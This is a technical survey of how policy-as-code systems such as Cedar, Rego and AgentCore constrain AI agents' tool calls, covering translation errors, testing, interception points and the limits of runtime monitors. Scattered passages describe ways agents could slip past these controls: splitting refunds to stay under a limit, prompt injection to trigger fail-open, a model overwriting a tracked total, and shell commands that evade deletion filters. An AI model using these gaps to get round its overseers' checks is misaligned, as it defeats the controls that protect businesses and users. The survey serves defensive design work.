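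Two rules matched more often than any others, 416 times each. Both block every write until the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed it. That is a sensible precaution in a hospital, but these were recordings, so the agent could not respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation. A live agent might have asked and then finished the task, or it might have given up. Mondl and colleagues state that they measured coverage, not usefulness, and warn that developers may switch off a policy that gets in the way too often.

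The coverage claim is also hard to check, because the paper doesn't report how many of the 88 rules the Cedar policy covers. The published files contain 19 Cedar rules marked as coming from the policy text, though one Cedar rule may cover several written ones. Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed another 20 from the code of the server the other researchers had built, and those 20 account for about a third of all blocks.

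Several of the published rules are valid but doubtful translations of the written policy. For example, the policy requires the agent to retrieve only what it needs, but the Cedar rule bans requests for more than 50 records at once, a number the researchers chose themselves.

Two rules about urgency work badly together. The policy text allows the priority "stat" (immediate) only if the user asked for urgency. A rule from the server's code blocks any stated priority other than "stat". The agent can therefore place a routine order only by omitting the priority, and a doctor who asks for "routine" by name gets a refusal. A check for contradictions finds none, because some orders still satisfy both rules. Comments in the files show that an earlier draft blocked "stat" even when the user had asked for it.

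*ActGov* (2026) describes a system in which a model drafts policies and then uses records of ordinary tasks to find rules that are too strict. *NOMOS* (2026) adds a mechanical check for rules that block themselves, and has the model read the document several times and take a majority vote. Voting should reduce occasional errors, but it won't help if the model misreads a sentence the same way each time.

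### Tests that share the policy's mistakes

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a similar tool for Rego. A language model extracts the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose from each sentence. The tool writes Rego from these elements, compiles it and generates tests for requests that the policy should allow and requests that it should deny.

The researchers gave the tool 485 access control sentences. The tool rejected 96 as unclear and produced Rego that compiled for 371 of the other 389 (95.3%). Of those 371 policies, 82.2% passed the tests for allowed requests and 98.9% passed the tests for denied ones.

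The second figure is less impressive because the tool's policies deny by default, so a policy that allowed nothing would pass every test for denied requests. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the failures to the tests rather than the Rego code.

Passing the tests is also weak evidence that the policy matches the instruction, since the tool derives the tests from the same six elements as the policy. If the model misses "during business hours" in a sentence, both the policy and the tests will omit the time restriction, and the policy will pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy recognise this problem and plan to have a separate model or a person produce the tests.

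### Who approves the meaning

When a model writes the rule and a solver checks it against an approved target, the person responsible no longer needs to know Cedar or work out how dozens of rules interact. They still have to judge whether each small statement matches the sentence it came from, and AutoCedar's 19 wrong policies show that the errors now occur at this step.

A second model is an inexpensive reviewer, but it may misread the instruction in the same way as the first, as it did with the producer. Translating the finished rule back into English makes it easier to compare with the original. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* uses this method and reports that 95.7% of its translations were faithful, although only 30–64% matched the human annotations exactly. With a gap that wide, the faithfulness figure depends heavily on who decides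 whether two versions mean the same thing.

People may do better, particularly if they see a clear summary, as reviewers did in the PolicySummarizer study. But the CyberChair document alone has 116 sentences about access, and AutoCedar's target for it led to 79 checks. A reviewer with that many pieces to approve may start approving them without reading, as users of coding agents seem to do with permission prompts. It would make sense for reviewers to focus most on the schema, because no later step can correct it, and on any new rule that makes the policy more permissive.

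*Sapien* (2026) argues that people can be left out altogether. In its system, a model writes a new policy for each task from the user's request, and nobody audits it. This may be the only practical choice for a policy that lasts ten minutes, since few users would read a page of rules before asking about a parcel. Human review is more practical for a standing policy. The shop's refund rules might stay in force for years, and checking each one against the sentence it was translated from would take a few minutes.

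Someone who carefully reviews each written sentence can still miss a rule that nobody wrote down. For example, if the manual never mentions trainees because every manager knows they don't handle refunds, AutoCedar's floor for refunds will include trainees, and the solver will reject any policy that excludes them.

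## Testing policies and the systems that enforce them

A policy test consists of an example request and the decision its author expects, and software checks whether the policy gives that decision. Such examples can help people notice a missing rule. A manager who never wrote down that trainees don't handle refunds may still spot the mistake in a list of examples where a trainee is allowed to issue one.

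Even a correct policy needs an engine that evaluates it correctly and an interception point that passes the whole request to that engine. Testing the policy text will not find faults in either one.

### Tests, coverage and mutants

Take the shop's first two refund rules, the permit for amounts up to $250 and the ban on refunds by trainees. A developer might write three tests:

| Request | Expected decision |
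|---|---|
| Experienced employee, $180 | Allow |
| Experienced employee, $400 | Deny |
| Trainee, $100 | Deny |

The policy passes all three. Rule coverage is one measure of how thorough the tests are. Shen defines it as the share of rules that take part in evaluating the test requests. Condition coverage is the same measure for conditions. Both are 100% here, but coverage shows only that the tests used a rule or condition, not that it is right. The faulty rule that let senior staff refund $9,000 would have counted as covered if a single test had a senior employee cancel an order.

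Mutation testing is more demanding. A tool makes one small change to the policy, producing a mutant, and reruns the tests. If any test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant survives, which means the tests don't detect the change.

| Change to the policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete the ban on trainees | The third test fails |
| Delete the limit on the amount | The second test fails |
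| Change `<= 250` to `< 250` | Survives |
| Change `250` to `350` | Survives |
| Delete `principal.hasTag("role") &&` from the ban | Survives |

Two more tests, at exactly $250 and $251, would kill the third and fourth mutants. No test can kill the last one, because it doesn't change the decision on any request. If a user has no role, the shortened condition causes an error, so Cedar ignores the ban and the refund goes through as before. Mutants like this are called equivalent, although Cedar's validator would reject this one. Someone has to separate equivalent mutants from the survivors that reveal a missing test.

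Martin and Xie, whose work Shen surveys, were the first to apply mutation testing to access policies. Their tool also writes the tests, by reversing the decision of one rule at a time and using an analysis program to find a request that gets different decisions under the original policy and the mutant. A person still has to review the tests, because the tool takes the expected decision from the current policy. If that policy wrongly lets trainees make refunds, the tool will write a test that requires trainees to have that permission, and the test will fail when somebody fixes the policy.

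*Ajar* (2026) mutates an agent's tool calls instead of the policy. It sets numbers to their boundary values, leaves arguments out and supplies arguments of the wrong type. It also tries the same call at every point in a run where the agent's defences make a decision. The rule that produces each call also determines the right answer, so nobody has to label the calls by hand. Leaving out the amount would have exposed the gap in the shop's refund limit that a solver could miss. But *Ajar* changes one argument at a time, so it would not find a defence that fails only when two arguments change together.

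### Defects in real policies

In *RegoMender*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) compiled RegoBench, a collection of 1,159 defects that developers had fixed in policies written in Rego for Open Policy Agent (OPA). They searched 2,847 GitHub repositories and found 54,821 possible repairs. They removed duplicates, cosmetic edits and repairs that involved several files, then ran OPA's tools on the policy before and after each remaining change. They kept a defect only if the old version failed OPA's built-in check or its tests and the new version passed both.

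| First error found | Defects |
|---|---|
| The code doesn't parse | 348 |
| Type errors, such as a function with the wrong number of arguments | 209 |
| The code passes OPA's check but fails a test | 196 |
| Undefined names or faulty imports | 162 |
| Wrong operator for assigning or comparing values, or a name used outside its scope | 93 |
| Missing or unexpected fields in the input | 81 |
| Conflicting or circular rules, or faulty defaults | 70 |

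The collection can't include mistakes that neither the check nor the tests caught, which are the mistakes most likely to leave a policy too broad for years. The 17% of defects that only a test revealed is therefore a poor measure of how common logic errors are. The table also counts only the first error in each policy. In 698 cases, fixing that error exposed one of a different kind. The parsing errors include conflicts with a newer version of Rego's syntax, so some of those policies may have been valid when their developers wrote them.

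Zhang and colleagues illustrate a more dangerous fault with a policy for Kubernetes, a system that runs software in containers. The policy requires every pod, a group of containers that run together, to have three labels: `app`, `env` and `owner`. A deny rule reads the pod's labels with this line and checks which of the three are missing:

```
labels = input.request.object.metadata.labels
```

If a pod has only two of the labels, the rule denies it. If a pod has no `labels` field at all, the expression on the right has no value. Rego doesn't report an error in this case. It treats the whole rule as not matching, so the rule produces no denial and the pod with no labels gets through. The repaired line supplies an empty set of labels when the field is missing:

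```
labels := object.get(input.request.object.metadata, "labels", {})
```

All three labels then count as missing, and the rule denies the pod. A test with one missing label would run every line of the faulty rule and still pass. To find the fault, a developer has to think of leaving out the whole field.

Zhang and colleagues also built a team of language-model agents that repairs Rego policies using the output of OPA's tools. The agents repaired 77.9% of the defects. However, a repair counted as successful if the tests passed, so a fix that widened access in a way no test covered would also have counted.

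### How open-source projects use policy-as-code

*An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) examined 399 GitHub projects that used at least one of nine policy-as-code tools. The largest group, 147 projects (37%), was documentation, tutorials and demonstrations. Another 127 were libraries and other reusable tools, 68 managed infrastructure, and 50 were applications.

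OPA was the most common tool, appearing in 29% of the projects and accounting for 62% of the policy files. Cedar appeared in 4% of the projects. About 85% of projects used only one tool.

The researchers had a language model classify a sample of 373 policy files by main purpose, then corrected its labels. Of these files, 65.4% were mainly for security and 21.3% were mainly for compliance with company standards or outside rules. The rest dealt with costs, deployment and automated workflows.

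Much of the policy code that developers can read online is therefore teaching material. Developers who copy a tutorial rule like the one for pod labels also copy its fault. The study didn't measure how many projects test their policies, and private companies may work differently. It also provides little evidence about agents, because only seven projects involved running machine learning models or AI research, and the researchers collected the sample before AWS released AgentCore's policy component.

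### Log-only mode

Tests cover only the requests that somebody thought of. Log-only mode records a new rule's decisions without enforcing them, which shows how the rule would treat the requests that people and agents are making now.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two LOG_ONLY settings in AgentCore. The first applies to a single rule, while the other rules continue to work normally. The second applies to a gateway's whole policy engine and takes precedence over the first. A gateway left in log-only mode blocks nothing, even if the list of policies shows every rule as active.

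For each log-only rule, AgentCore counts how often the rule matched and how often it would have changed a decision. According to AWS, if the count of changed decisions stays at zero, enforcing the rule will not block current traffic. An administrator can then enforce the rule and return it to log-only if problems appear.

AgentCore compares each log-only rule with the active rules but not with the other log-only rules, so its counts can be misleading. Suppose the shop tries out both the permit that gives senior staff every order tool and the `forbid` on refunds above $250. A senior employee's agent requests a $9,000 refund, which the active rules deny. AgentCore reports that the permit would have changed this decision and that the `forbid` would not, since the request was already denied. An administrator who discarded the `forbid` as useless and switched on the permit would let the $9,000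 refund through.

Log-only mode also helps in choosing thresholds for rules that depend on a score. For example, an AgentCore rule can block a call if a content filter's confidence that a message is violent exceeds 0.7. AWS recommends collecting scores from real traffic for days or weeks and having someone classify a sample of the messages before choosing the threshold. It should be low enough to catch threats but high enough to avoid blocking ordinary customers.

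A few weeks of traffic, like a 90-day log, may not include the accountants' yearly export. If nobody requests a $9,000 refund during the trial, the count for a rule that wrongly permits one will stay at zero.

### Why replay is weaker evidence for agents

A company can also replay old requests against a new policy. The results are good evidence of how the policy will affect a conventional program, because the program will keep sending much the same requests unless somebody changes its code or its users need something new.

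An agent's requests can change even when its code doesn't. *AgentAssay* (2026), which adapts mutation testing to agents, treats the prompt, the tools, the model and the information the model receives as the equivalent of source code. One of its mutations replaces "Summarize the document" with "Condense the document". Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues found that even irrelevant labels about response time made DeepSeek choose powerful tools too early more often. A log of one model's requests is therefore weak evidence of what a later model will request.

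The new policy can also change the agent's behaviour. Suppose the shop had no refund limit last month, and the log contains a $400 refund followed by an email telling the customer the money is on its way. When the shop replays the log under the $250 limit, the policy denies the refund and allows the email. A live agent would have received the refusal before it wrote the email. It might then have passed the case to a manager or issued two refunds of $250 and $150, each of which the policy allows, but the log contains neither response.

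A replay is reliable only up to the first call where the new policy's decision differs from the logged one, because every later call in the log follows from a result that the agent would not have received. For the same reason, Mondl and colleagues' replay couldn't show whether a live agent would have finished its tasks under their hospital policy.

Log-only mode has the same weakness, because the agent never receives the refusal. The shop has to enforce the rule somewhere to learn how an agent reacts. It could start in a test environment where the refund tool moves no money. Next it could enforce the rule for one team, using a condition on the staff member's token, and check what the agent does after each refusal before extending the rule to everyone else. It would need to repeat at least the test-environment step whenever it changes the model.

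### Replacing AWS's authorization engine

All these tests assume that the engine evaluates policies correctly. AWS's engine makes over a billion decisions per second for more than 200 services. By 2019, after about a decade of use, its developers struggled to be sure that a change would not alter decisions for existing customers. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes how AWS spent four years building a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that uses an SMT solver to check proofs about programs written in it.

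1. The developers wrote a simple specification of the old engine's behaviour that they could also run as a program. They proved 52 statements about it, including that a Deny rule overrides any Allow rule. They also compared an early version with the old engine on generated requests, which exposed 13 differences.
2. They wrote a faster engine and proved that it always gives the same answer as the specification. For matching wildcards, the specification is short but can take exponentially longer as the text grows. The fast version needs 220 lines, half of them only for the proof.
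3. They built a compiler that translates the Dafny code into readable Java, so that the people who ran the old engine could review it.
4. During 2023 they ran the new engine as a shadow, meaning that it evaluated real requests while the old engine still made the decisions. They began with 0.1% of requests and worked up to all of them.

Shadow testing revealed seven mismatches. In one, the developers had left milliseconds out of dates to simplify the proofs, reasoning that policy changes take seconds to spread across the cloud. The old engine used milliseconds, so the two engines answered some requests differently. Others involved rare cases in wildcard matching and in how computers store text.

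All seven came from errors in the specification. Dafny had correctly proved that the new engine matched it, so only a comparison with the old engine could reveal those errors.

The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ real requests. At a billion requests per second, that is about 12 days of traffic, so they may not include a case that arises once a year. After the switch in 2024, AWS kept running the old engine alongside the new one for another month and found no differences. This is very strong evidence that the two engines behave alike, but not that the old engine was always right. The new one would reproduce any mistake that customers had come to rely on.

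The new engine is about three times as fast, but the proofs were hard to maintain because unrelated changes kept breaking them. These breakages delayed releases by up to 14 days. To make the proofs for the text-handling code more stable, the developers expanded that code from 800 lines to 1,200, of which 1,100 were proof.

### Testing Cedar against a model

Cedar's developers chose a less laborious method. Their proofs about how Cedar combines rules apply to a model of it written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Customers use a separate engine written in Rust, which is more than nine times as long as the model.

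AWS checks that the two agree by generating millions of random inputs every day, each containing a policy, some data and a request. The generator creates a schema first, then data that fit the schema, and finally policies and requests that use the data. If it created each part independently, most policies would refer to users or attributes that don't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise error-handling code.

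These comparisons and related random tests found 21 bugs, according to *How We Built Cedar*. Ten came from comparing the Rust code with the Lean model, including one in an outside software package for reading network addresses. AWS later replaced that package with its own. Another eight were cases where Cedar wrote out a policy, read it back in and did not get the same policy. In the last three, policies approved by the validator still caused errors. Work on the proofs uncovered four more bugs, all in the validator's design, including one that could have made the validator run forever.

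Chakarov and colleagues argue that their engine offers more assurance than Cedar because they proved the implementation correct, whereas random tests can only sample Cedar's behaviour. Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026) make a similar criticism of Cedar in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*. They generate the enforcement code directly from a specification, so there is no separate engine to compare with it. But they concede that both their method and Cedar's relocate trust rather than eliminate it.

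The verified code still depends on the proof tools, a C compiler and a short handwritten step that copies each part of the request into a fixed position. If that step used the wrong position, the code would correctly evaluate the wrong request. The policy language also has no wildcards.

The criticism applies to AWS's Dafny engine too, because AWS has to trust the specification, Dafny and the compiler that produces the Java code. Moving trust is still worthwhile if the parts that must now be trusted are easier to check. AWS tested the compiler on random programs, and the shadow tests exercised the specification, the proofs and the compiled code together.

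In the real failures that Iammongkol and colleagues describe, the policies were correct. OPNsense, a firewall product, checked whether a permitted web address appeared anywhere in the address a user requested. A user could therefore reach the account management pages by adding a permitted address to the end of a forbidden one. The code that compared the request with the policy was wrong, so a better policy would not have helped.

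### One policy at four interception points

A company may check an agent's tool calls in several places and expect the same policy to work in all of them. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested this expectation on Oathpost, a system for governing agents. Shaw built Oathpost, wrote its tests and chose the faults to plant in it, so the study is more useful for its method and the problems it found than as an independent assessment.

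Oathpost can intercept a call in four places:

- **In the agent's own code**, through a wrapper around each tool.
- **At a gateway** in front of an MCP server, much like the one in AgentCore.
- **At a web proxy** that handles the agent's network traffic.
- **In a hook**, a program that a coding agent runs before each tool call.

All four send their requests to the same decision point. Shaw used the 186 test cases supplied with Oathpost and generated 1,360 more with unusual inputs, such as numbers written as text, lookalike letters and alternative spellings of network addresses. Of these 1,546 cases, 1,540 could go through the decision point. The wrapper could carry all of them and served as the baseline.

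For each case that another interception point could carry, Shaw compared that point's decision, reasons and record with the wrapper's. All 1,865 comparisons matched, which shows that the interception points passed on those requests correctly. The agreement is unsurprising because the same decision point answered every time. The table shows how many cases each interception point could carry.

| What the rule checks | All cases | Gateway | Proxy | Hook |
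|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is calling | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Which tool | 35 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Arguments | 266 | 266 | 266 | 261 |
| Destination | 859 | 3 | 831 | 3 |
| How often | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| On whose behalf | 336 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 1,540 | 345 (22%) | 1,173 (76%) | 347 (23%) |

The percentages depend heavily on the choice of cases, since more than half concern destinations. Most of the gaps come from how Shaw's tests used the gateway and the hook. With a different test setup, the gateway might carry another 878 cases and the hook another 857. The remaining gaps are real limits. For example, an ordinary web request has no field for the chain of people and agents the caller is acting for.

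These limits matter because a missing field can let a call through. If a call reaches the decision point without a destination, Oathpost does not apply any rule about destinations, even one that lists the only permitted destinations, and allows the call. The pod with no labels got past the Rego rule in the same way. A company that relies on such a list has to check that its interception point sends the destination.

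The interception point also affects speed. On Shaw's laptop, the median decision took 39.5 milliseconds with the wrapper, 43.9 with the hook, 54.7 with the proxy and 91.8 with the gateway.

### How many faults Oathpost's tests missed

Shaw planted ten kinds of fault in the gateway, the proxy and the hook, such as forwarding a call that the decision point had denied. The tests detected the fault in all 2,660 cases where it could make a difference. The result is weaker than it sounds because the faults came from the test suite's own list.

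One kind of fault removed the call's arguments before the request reached the decision point. In 97 of 217 cases the decision stayed the same, and the tests detected the fault only because they also compared the request the decision point received with the original. Tests that checked only decisions would miss such a fault until somebody added a rule that depended on the lost argument.

In mutation testing, Shaw made 149 small changes to the code of the gateway, the proxy and the hook, and the supplied tests missed 73 of them. One of those 73 changes removed the field that records on whose authority the agent makes a call, though some of the generated cases did detect it.

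Oathpost evaluates each request with two engines, one written in Python and the other in OPA, and makes no decision if they disagree about which rules the request breaks. Of 343 working mutants of the engines and their shared code, 228 (66%) made the engines disagree in at least one case. Another 86 (25%) survived every test. Some survivors behave exactly like the original code, so the tests missed at most 25% of the faults.

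Comparing two engines can't reveal a mistake that both make. Five mutants in the shared code changed both engines' decisions identically, and only tests with a handwritten expected decision caught them. The 1,360 generated cases had no expected decisions, so they checked only whether the engines agreed. They raised the number of engine mutants detected only from 243 to 249, but they also found the study's one real defect.

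### When no decision arrives

If a decision point crashes or an interception point cannot reach it, the system can either refuse the call (fail closed) or let it proceed (fail open). Oathpost fails open by default and raises an alert, even for roles whose policy it otherwise enforces.

The defect was in a preliminary check in the hook. In five generated cases, the check could not process an unusual argument value, so the hook never queried the decision point. The wrapper, the gateway and the proxy all forwarded the same calls to the decision point, which denied them.

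The hook refused the call when set to fail closed, but left no record of a decision. When set to fail open, it gave no verdict and left the call to the coding agent's own permission process. Oathpost only added one to a count of missing records. Shaw tested this with a stand-in for the decision point and no real coding agent, so the study doesn't show whether an agent would have run such a call.

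Fail-open defaults are riskier with agents than with conventional programs. The decision point usually goes down by accident, and a fixed program can't cause an outage by choosing different arguments. But an agent writes its own arguments, so an attacker could have used prompt injection to make it trigger this failure on purpose.

Failing closed can also lock out legitimate users, as S3 may do when a solver times out. Shaw still recommends it for every role whose policy a company means to enforce. This makes sense for the shop's refunds, because stopping them for an hour would annoy some customers, but issuing them without a limit for that long could cost far more than $250.

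## Whether policy analysis can cover sequences of agent actions

The proof that no refund exceeds $250 covers every request that could reach the decision point, whether the agent is working normally, has misread the task or is following instructions hidden in a customer's email. But it applies to each refund separately, and an agent can do harm through several calls that are each acceptable on their own.

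### Proving things about the policy instead of the agent

AWS argues that if software checks every tool call, the agent can act freely within the limits the rules set. AWS adds that this approach only scales if policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. Policies made up of a few rules about amounts and job roles clearly are. For example, a solver can prove that a policy blocks any $9,000 refund, even though nobody can prove that a large model will never request one.

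Let φ be a property of a single request, such as "this is not a refund above $250". If the solver proves that every request the policy allows has this property, then for any sequence of allowed calls r₁ to rₙ:

φ(r₁) ∧ φ(r₂) ∧ … ∧ φ(rₙ)

The proof holds regardless of the order or number of calls, or which model makes them. The shop's old logs would become weaker evidence if it replaced its model.

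*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) takes the same approach to downloadable skills. It treats the model as an adversary that may attempt any call, and assumes only that the surrounding software can intercept each one. A tool can analyze a skill's scripts in advance because they are ordinary programs, but it can't analyze the model's choices that way, so the software checks the model's calls instead.

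This argument is sound, but it shows only that the agent stays within the limits, not that everything the limits allow is acceptable.

### Arguments that a rule can't interpret

A refund amount is easy to limit because the tool does the same thing with every number. Other arguments have effects that a rule can't determine from their text.

| Tool | What a rule can restrict | What it can't determine |
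|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` | The amount | Whether the lamp was really broken |
| `send_email` | The recipient's address | Whether the text promises something the shop can't deliver |
| A command line | The text of the command | What the programs it starts will do |

The command line is the hardest of these. A rule against commands containing `rm`, which deletes files, doesn't stop `find . -delete` or `python cleanup.py`. In the second case, the instruction to delete is inside the file, which the agent may have written a moment earlier with a call the policy allowed. Even a short list of permitted commands can fail, because a command that runs a project's tests will run whatever a coding agent has put in them.

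A company can avoid some of this by giving the agent narrower tools. The shop could replace `send_email` with a tool that takes only an order number and sends a fixed refund notice to the address on that order. A rule could then cover everything the tool does, but the agent could no longer answer an unusual question.

### How many requirements code can enforce

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) measured how many of an agent's rules can be enforced by ordinary code. They reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. Of these, 49 gave the agent no safety rules, and another 19 gave only goals, such as refusing anything unsafe, without defining "unsafe". Only five had checkable rules that applied to all of an agent's tasks.

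The researchers chose two of those five, an airline's booking agent (τ²-Bench) and a voice assistant for cars (CAR-bench). They added their own policy for MedAgentBench, which Mondl and colleagues later translated into Cedar. They then sorted the requirements by whether a "symbolic guardrail", a check in ordinary program code, could enforce them.

| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable in code |
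|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 requirements. Most compared a call's arguments with existing records, for example to confirm that a ticket belonged to the customer who wanted to cancel it. Others restricted the format of the model's output, made the software ask the user for confirmation, or replaced the model's reply with fixed text. The other five requirements, all medical, needed rules about the order of calls or the flow of data.

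The other 33 requirements included rules about tone, bans on making up information and instructions that call for judgement. One bars the airline's agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Hong and colleagues suggest that code could block the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is precise, but it would also block the tools for a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

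Sequences may matter more often than the five medical requirements suggest. The airline's agent must not cancel a trip if the customer has already flown part of it. That rule depends on past events, but the airline's database records them, so a check on one call is enough. Hong and colleagues also classed rules about the order of a conversation, such as getting the customer's details before the trip's, as unenforceable. The benchmark tasks are separate conversations, so there is little reason for their rules to include a daily total.

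### Effects on completed work

Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without the guardrails. The second column gives the share of runs without guardrails in which the agent broke at least one rule that the guardrails enforce.

| Benchmark and model | Broke a rule | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
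| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the guardrails on, no run broke these rules, because the code rejected every call that would have broken them. More surprisingly, the agents also completed more tasks. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the error messages, which name the rule that blocked the call, so the agent can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result. Mondl and colleagues couldn't observe this effect because they replayed old recordings.

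The two gains on τ²-Bench may be due to chance, since the test had only 50 tasks. The gain on MedAgentBench is smaller when measured against agents that wrote raw web requests, which completed 64% of tasks. The MedAgentBench guardrails also enforced only 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements, partly because the researchers lacked the medical knowledge to write ten of the others. The results are good evidence that clear, narrow checks need not hinder an agent, but they don't show that a full hospital policy would be as harmless.

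GPT-4o and GPT-5 are now old, and newer models probably break fewer rules. There is still a case for guardrails, because a model that breaks a rule once in a thousand runs will do so regularly in a busy call centre.

### Ten refunds of $249

Cedar doesn't keep track of earlier calls, so the shop's agent could make ten $249 refunds, totaling $2,490, without breaking the $250 rule.

Suppose the shop wants to limit refunds to $1,000 a day for each staff member. Software outside Cedar can keep the total and add it to the context of each request. In an application that supplies its own context, the rule could be:

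```
forbid(
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) unless {
  context has refunded_today &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.refunded_today + context.input.amount <= 1000
};
```

Under this rule, Cedar allows the agent's first four $249 refunds, which total $996. It denies the fifth because that would bring the total to $1,245.

A solver can help to prove that the limit holds for any number of refunds. Let T be the total before a call, m the amount and T′ the total afterwards. The proof has three parts:

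1. At the start of the day, T = 0.
2. The policy allows a refund only if m > 0 and T + m ≤ 1000.
3. After each refund, T′ = T + m. After any other call, T′ = T.

T starts within the limit and no call can take it above the limit, so it stays within it all day, and nobody has to check every possible sequence. The condition m > 0 is needed because a "refund" of minus $900 might move no money but would lower the recorded total, allowing another $900 in refunds.

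The solver proves only the second part. The other two depend on whoever keeps the total, and there are several ways to get it wrong:

- **Simultaneous calls.** If the total is $747 and the agent requests two refunds of $249 at once, both requests may contain the same $747. Cedar allows both, and the real total becomes $1,245. The software has to reserve the first amount before it evaluates the second request.
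- **Timeouts.** The refund tool may pay the customer and then fail to confirm it. If the software counts only confirmed refunds, it will miss this one. Counting every attempt is safer, but failed attempts then use up the day's allowance.
- **A total the model can change.** If `refunded_today` were one of the tool's arguments, the model would supply it and could simply write 0.
- **Refunds made another way.** The total is also wrong if another program can run the refund function directly.

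The shop must also decide whose refunds to add up. A limit on each employee's total doesn't stop one customer from collecting $249 from each of ten employees.

With Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar, the shop wouldn't have to calculate the total itself, but the rule would still depend on a complete record of earlier calls.

### What a monitor can enforce

A limit on totals is one of many rules about sequences. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which of these rules software can enforce by watching a program and stopping it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor has information about the program's past steps and the one it is about to take, but not about later steps or what the program might have done instead. A gateway that checks tool calls is a monitor of this kind.

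Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

1. It judges each run of the program individually, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every violation happens at some definite point in the run.

With P for the policy, τ for the steps so far, σ for a run and σ[..i] for its first i steps, the second and third conditions are:

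P(τ) is false ⇒ P(τ followed by any σ) is false

P(σ) is false ⇒ P(σ[..i]) is false for some i

Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions safety properties. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens.

| Policy for the support agent | Can a monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|
| No refund exceeds $250 | Yes |
| Refunds never exceed $1,000 in a day | Yes, if it keeps a total |
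| The agent sends no email after reading a file | Yes, if it remembers whether the agent has read one |
| Every customer with a valid claim eventually gets a refund | No, because the agent could always still pay later |
| Emails reveal nothing about other customers | Not exactly, because this depends on what the agent would have written if the other customers' data had been different |

The third policy is based on one of Schneider's examples. The monitor starts in a state that allows sending and moves to one that forbids it when the program reads a file. Schneider warned that this works only if the monitor recognises every way to send a message, including obscure ones. An agent with a command line can send messages in a great many ways.

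Schneider also illustrated the limit in the fourth row, with a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the goods, but it can't make the seller deliver them.

A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. Suppose the shop requires a reply to every customer within an hour. The agent breaks this rule at a definite moment, but a monitor can't prevent that because it can't stop time from passing.

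A monitor that can add or suppress actions, as well as stop the program, can enforce some policies outside Schneider's class. The shop's gateway might, for example, issue an approved refund itself if the agent never did. But the gateway would then have the power to pay customers, so the shop would need rules for the gateway too.

Schneider's result is mostly encouraging for agents. Basin et al. (2012) cite access rules based on past actions as an example of what a monitor can enforce. Such rules include most limits on totals and on the order of calls. Hong and colleagues list three recent systems, AgentSpec, Agent-C and Maris, that restrict the order of an agent's tool calls using temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen before or after something else. One rule in their own study also restricts order, requiring the user to log in successfully before the agent can use any other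 tool.

Analyzing such rules in advance is harder than enforcing them, because an analyzer has to consider sequences as well as single requests. Metere proposes checking every sequence up to a fixed length. With ten declared capabilities and one symbol for anything undeclared, a computer can search all 11⁸ (about 214 million) sequences of eight calls. For 20 calls, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ sequences, too many to check one by one. The search also distinguishes calls by kind but not by amount, so it treats a $20 refund and a $249 refund as the same.

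The proof about the shop's daily total covers sequences of any length. But someone first had to think of a quantity that every call keeps within bounds, and there may be no obvious choice for a more complicated rule.

### Actions that change the permissions

In all these examples the rules stay fixed while the agent works, but in a cloud account some requests change the rules themselves. A principal with the permission `iam:PutRolePolicy` can give a role new permissions, and whoever takes on that role can then do things they couldn't do before. An analyst would like to know whether any sequence of such changes could give someone a permission they should never have.

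Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no general method can answer this. They represent permissions as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command checks that certain rights are present, then performs a fixed series of operations. Each operation adds or removes one right, or creates or destroys a subject or object.

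A command "leaks" a right if it adds the right to a cell that didn't have it. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every set of commands, every starting table and every right, whether some sequence of commands leaks that right. There is even a particular set of commands for which no algorithm gives the correct answer for every starting table.

The proof shows that the table can act as a general-purpose computer:

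1. Each subject stands for one cell of a computer's memory, and a right called `own` links it to the next.
2. Other rights represent the symbol stored in each cell and the computer's current state.
3. The commands change these rights in the same way that the computer's program would change its memory.
4. A chosen right appears only if the program finishes.

An algorithm that could always predict the leak could therefore predict whether any program will finish, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible.

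The question does have an answer under some restrictions:

| Restriction | Result |
|---|---|
| Each command performs only one operation | Decidable, and NP-complete if the commands are part of the question |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Decidable, and PSPACE-complete |

NP-complete problems have no known method that is fast in every case, and PSPACE-complete problems are thought to be harder still. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found a mistake in the original proof for single-operation commands. The proof had assumed that an analyst could ignore commands that remove rights. They corrected the proof, and the result stands.

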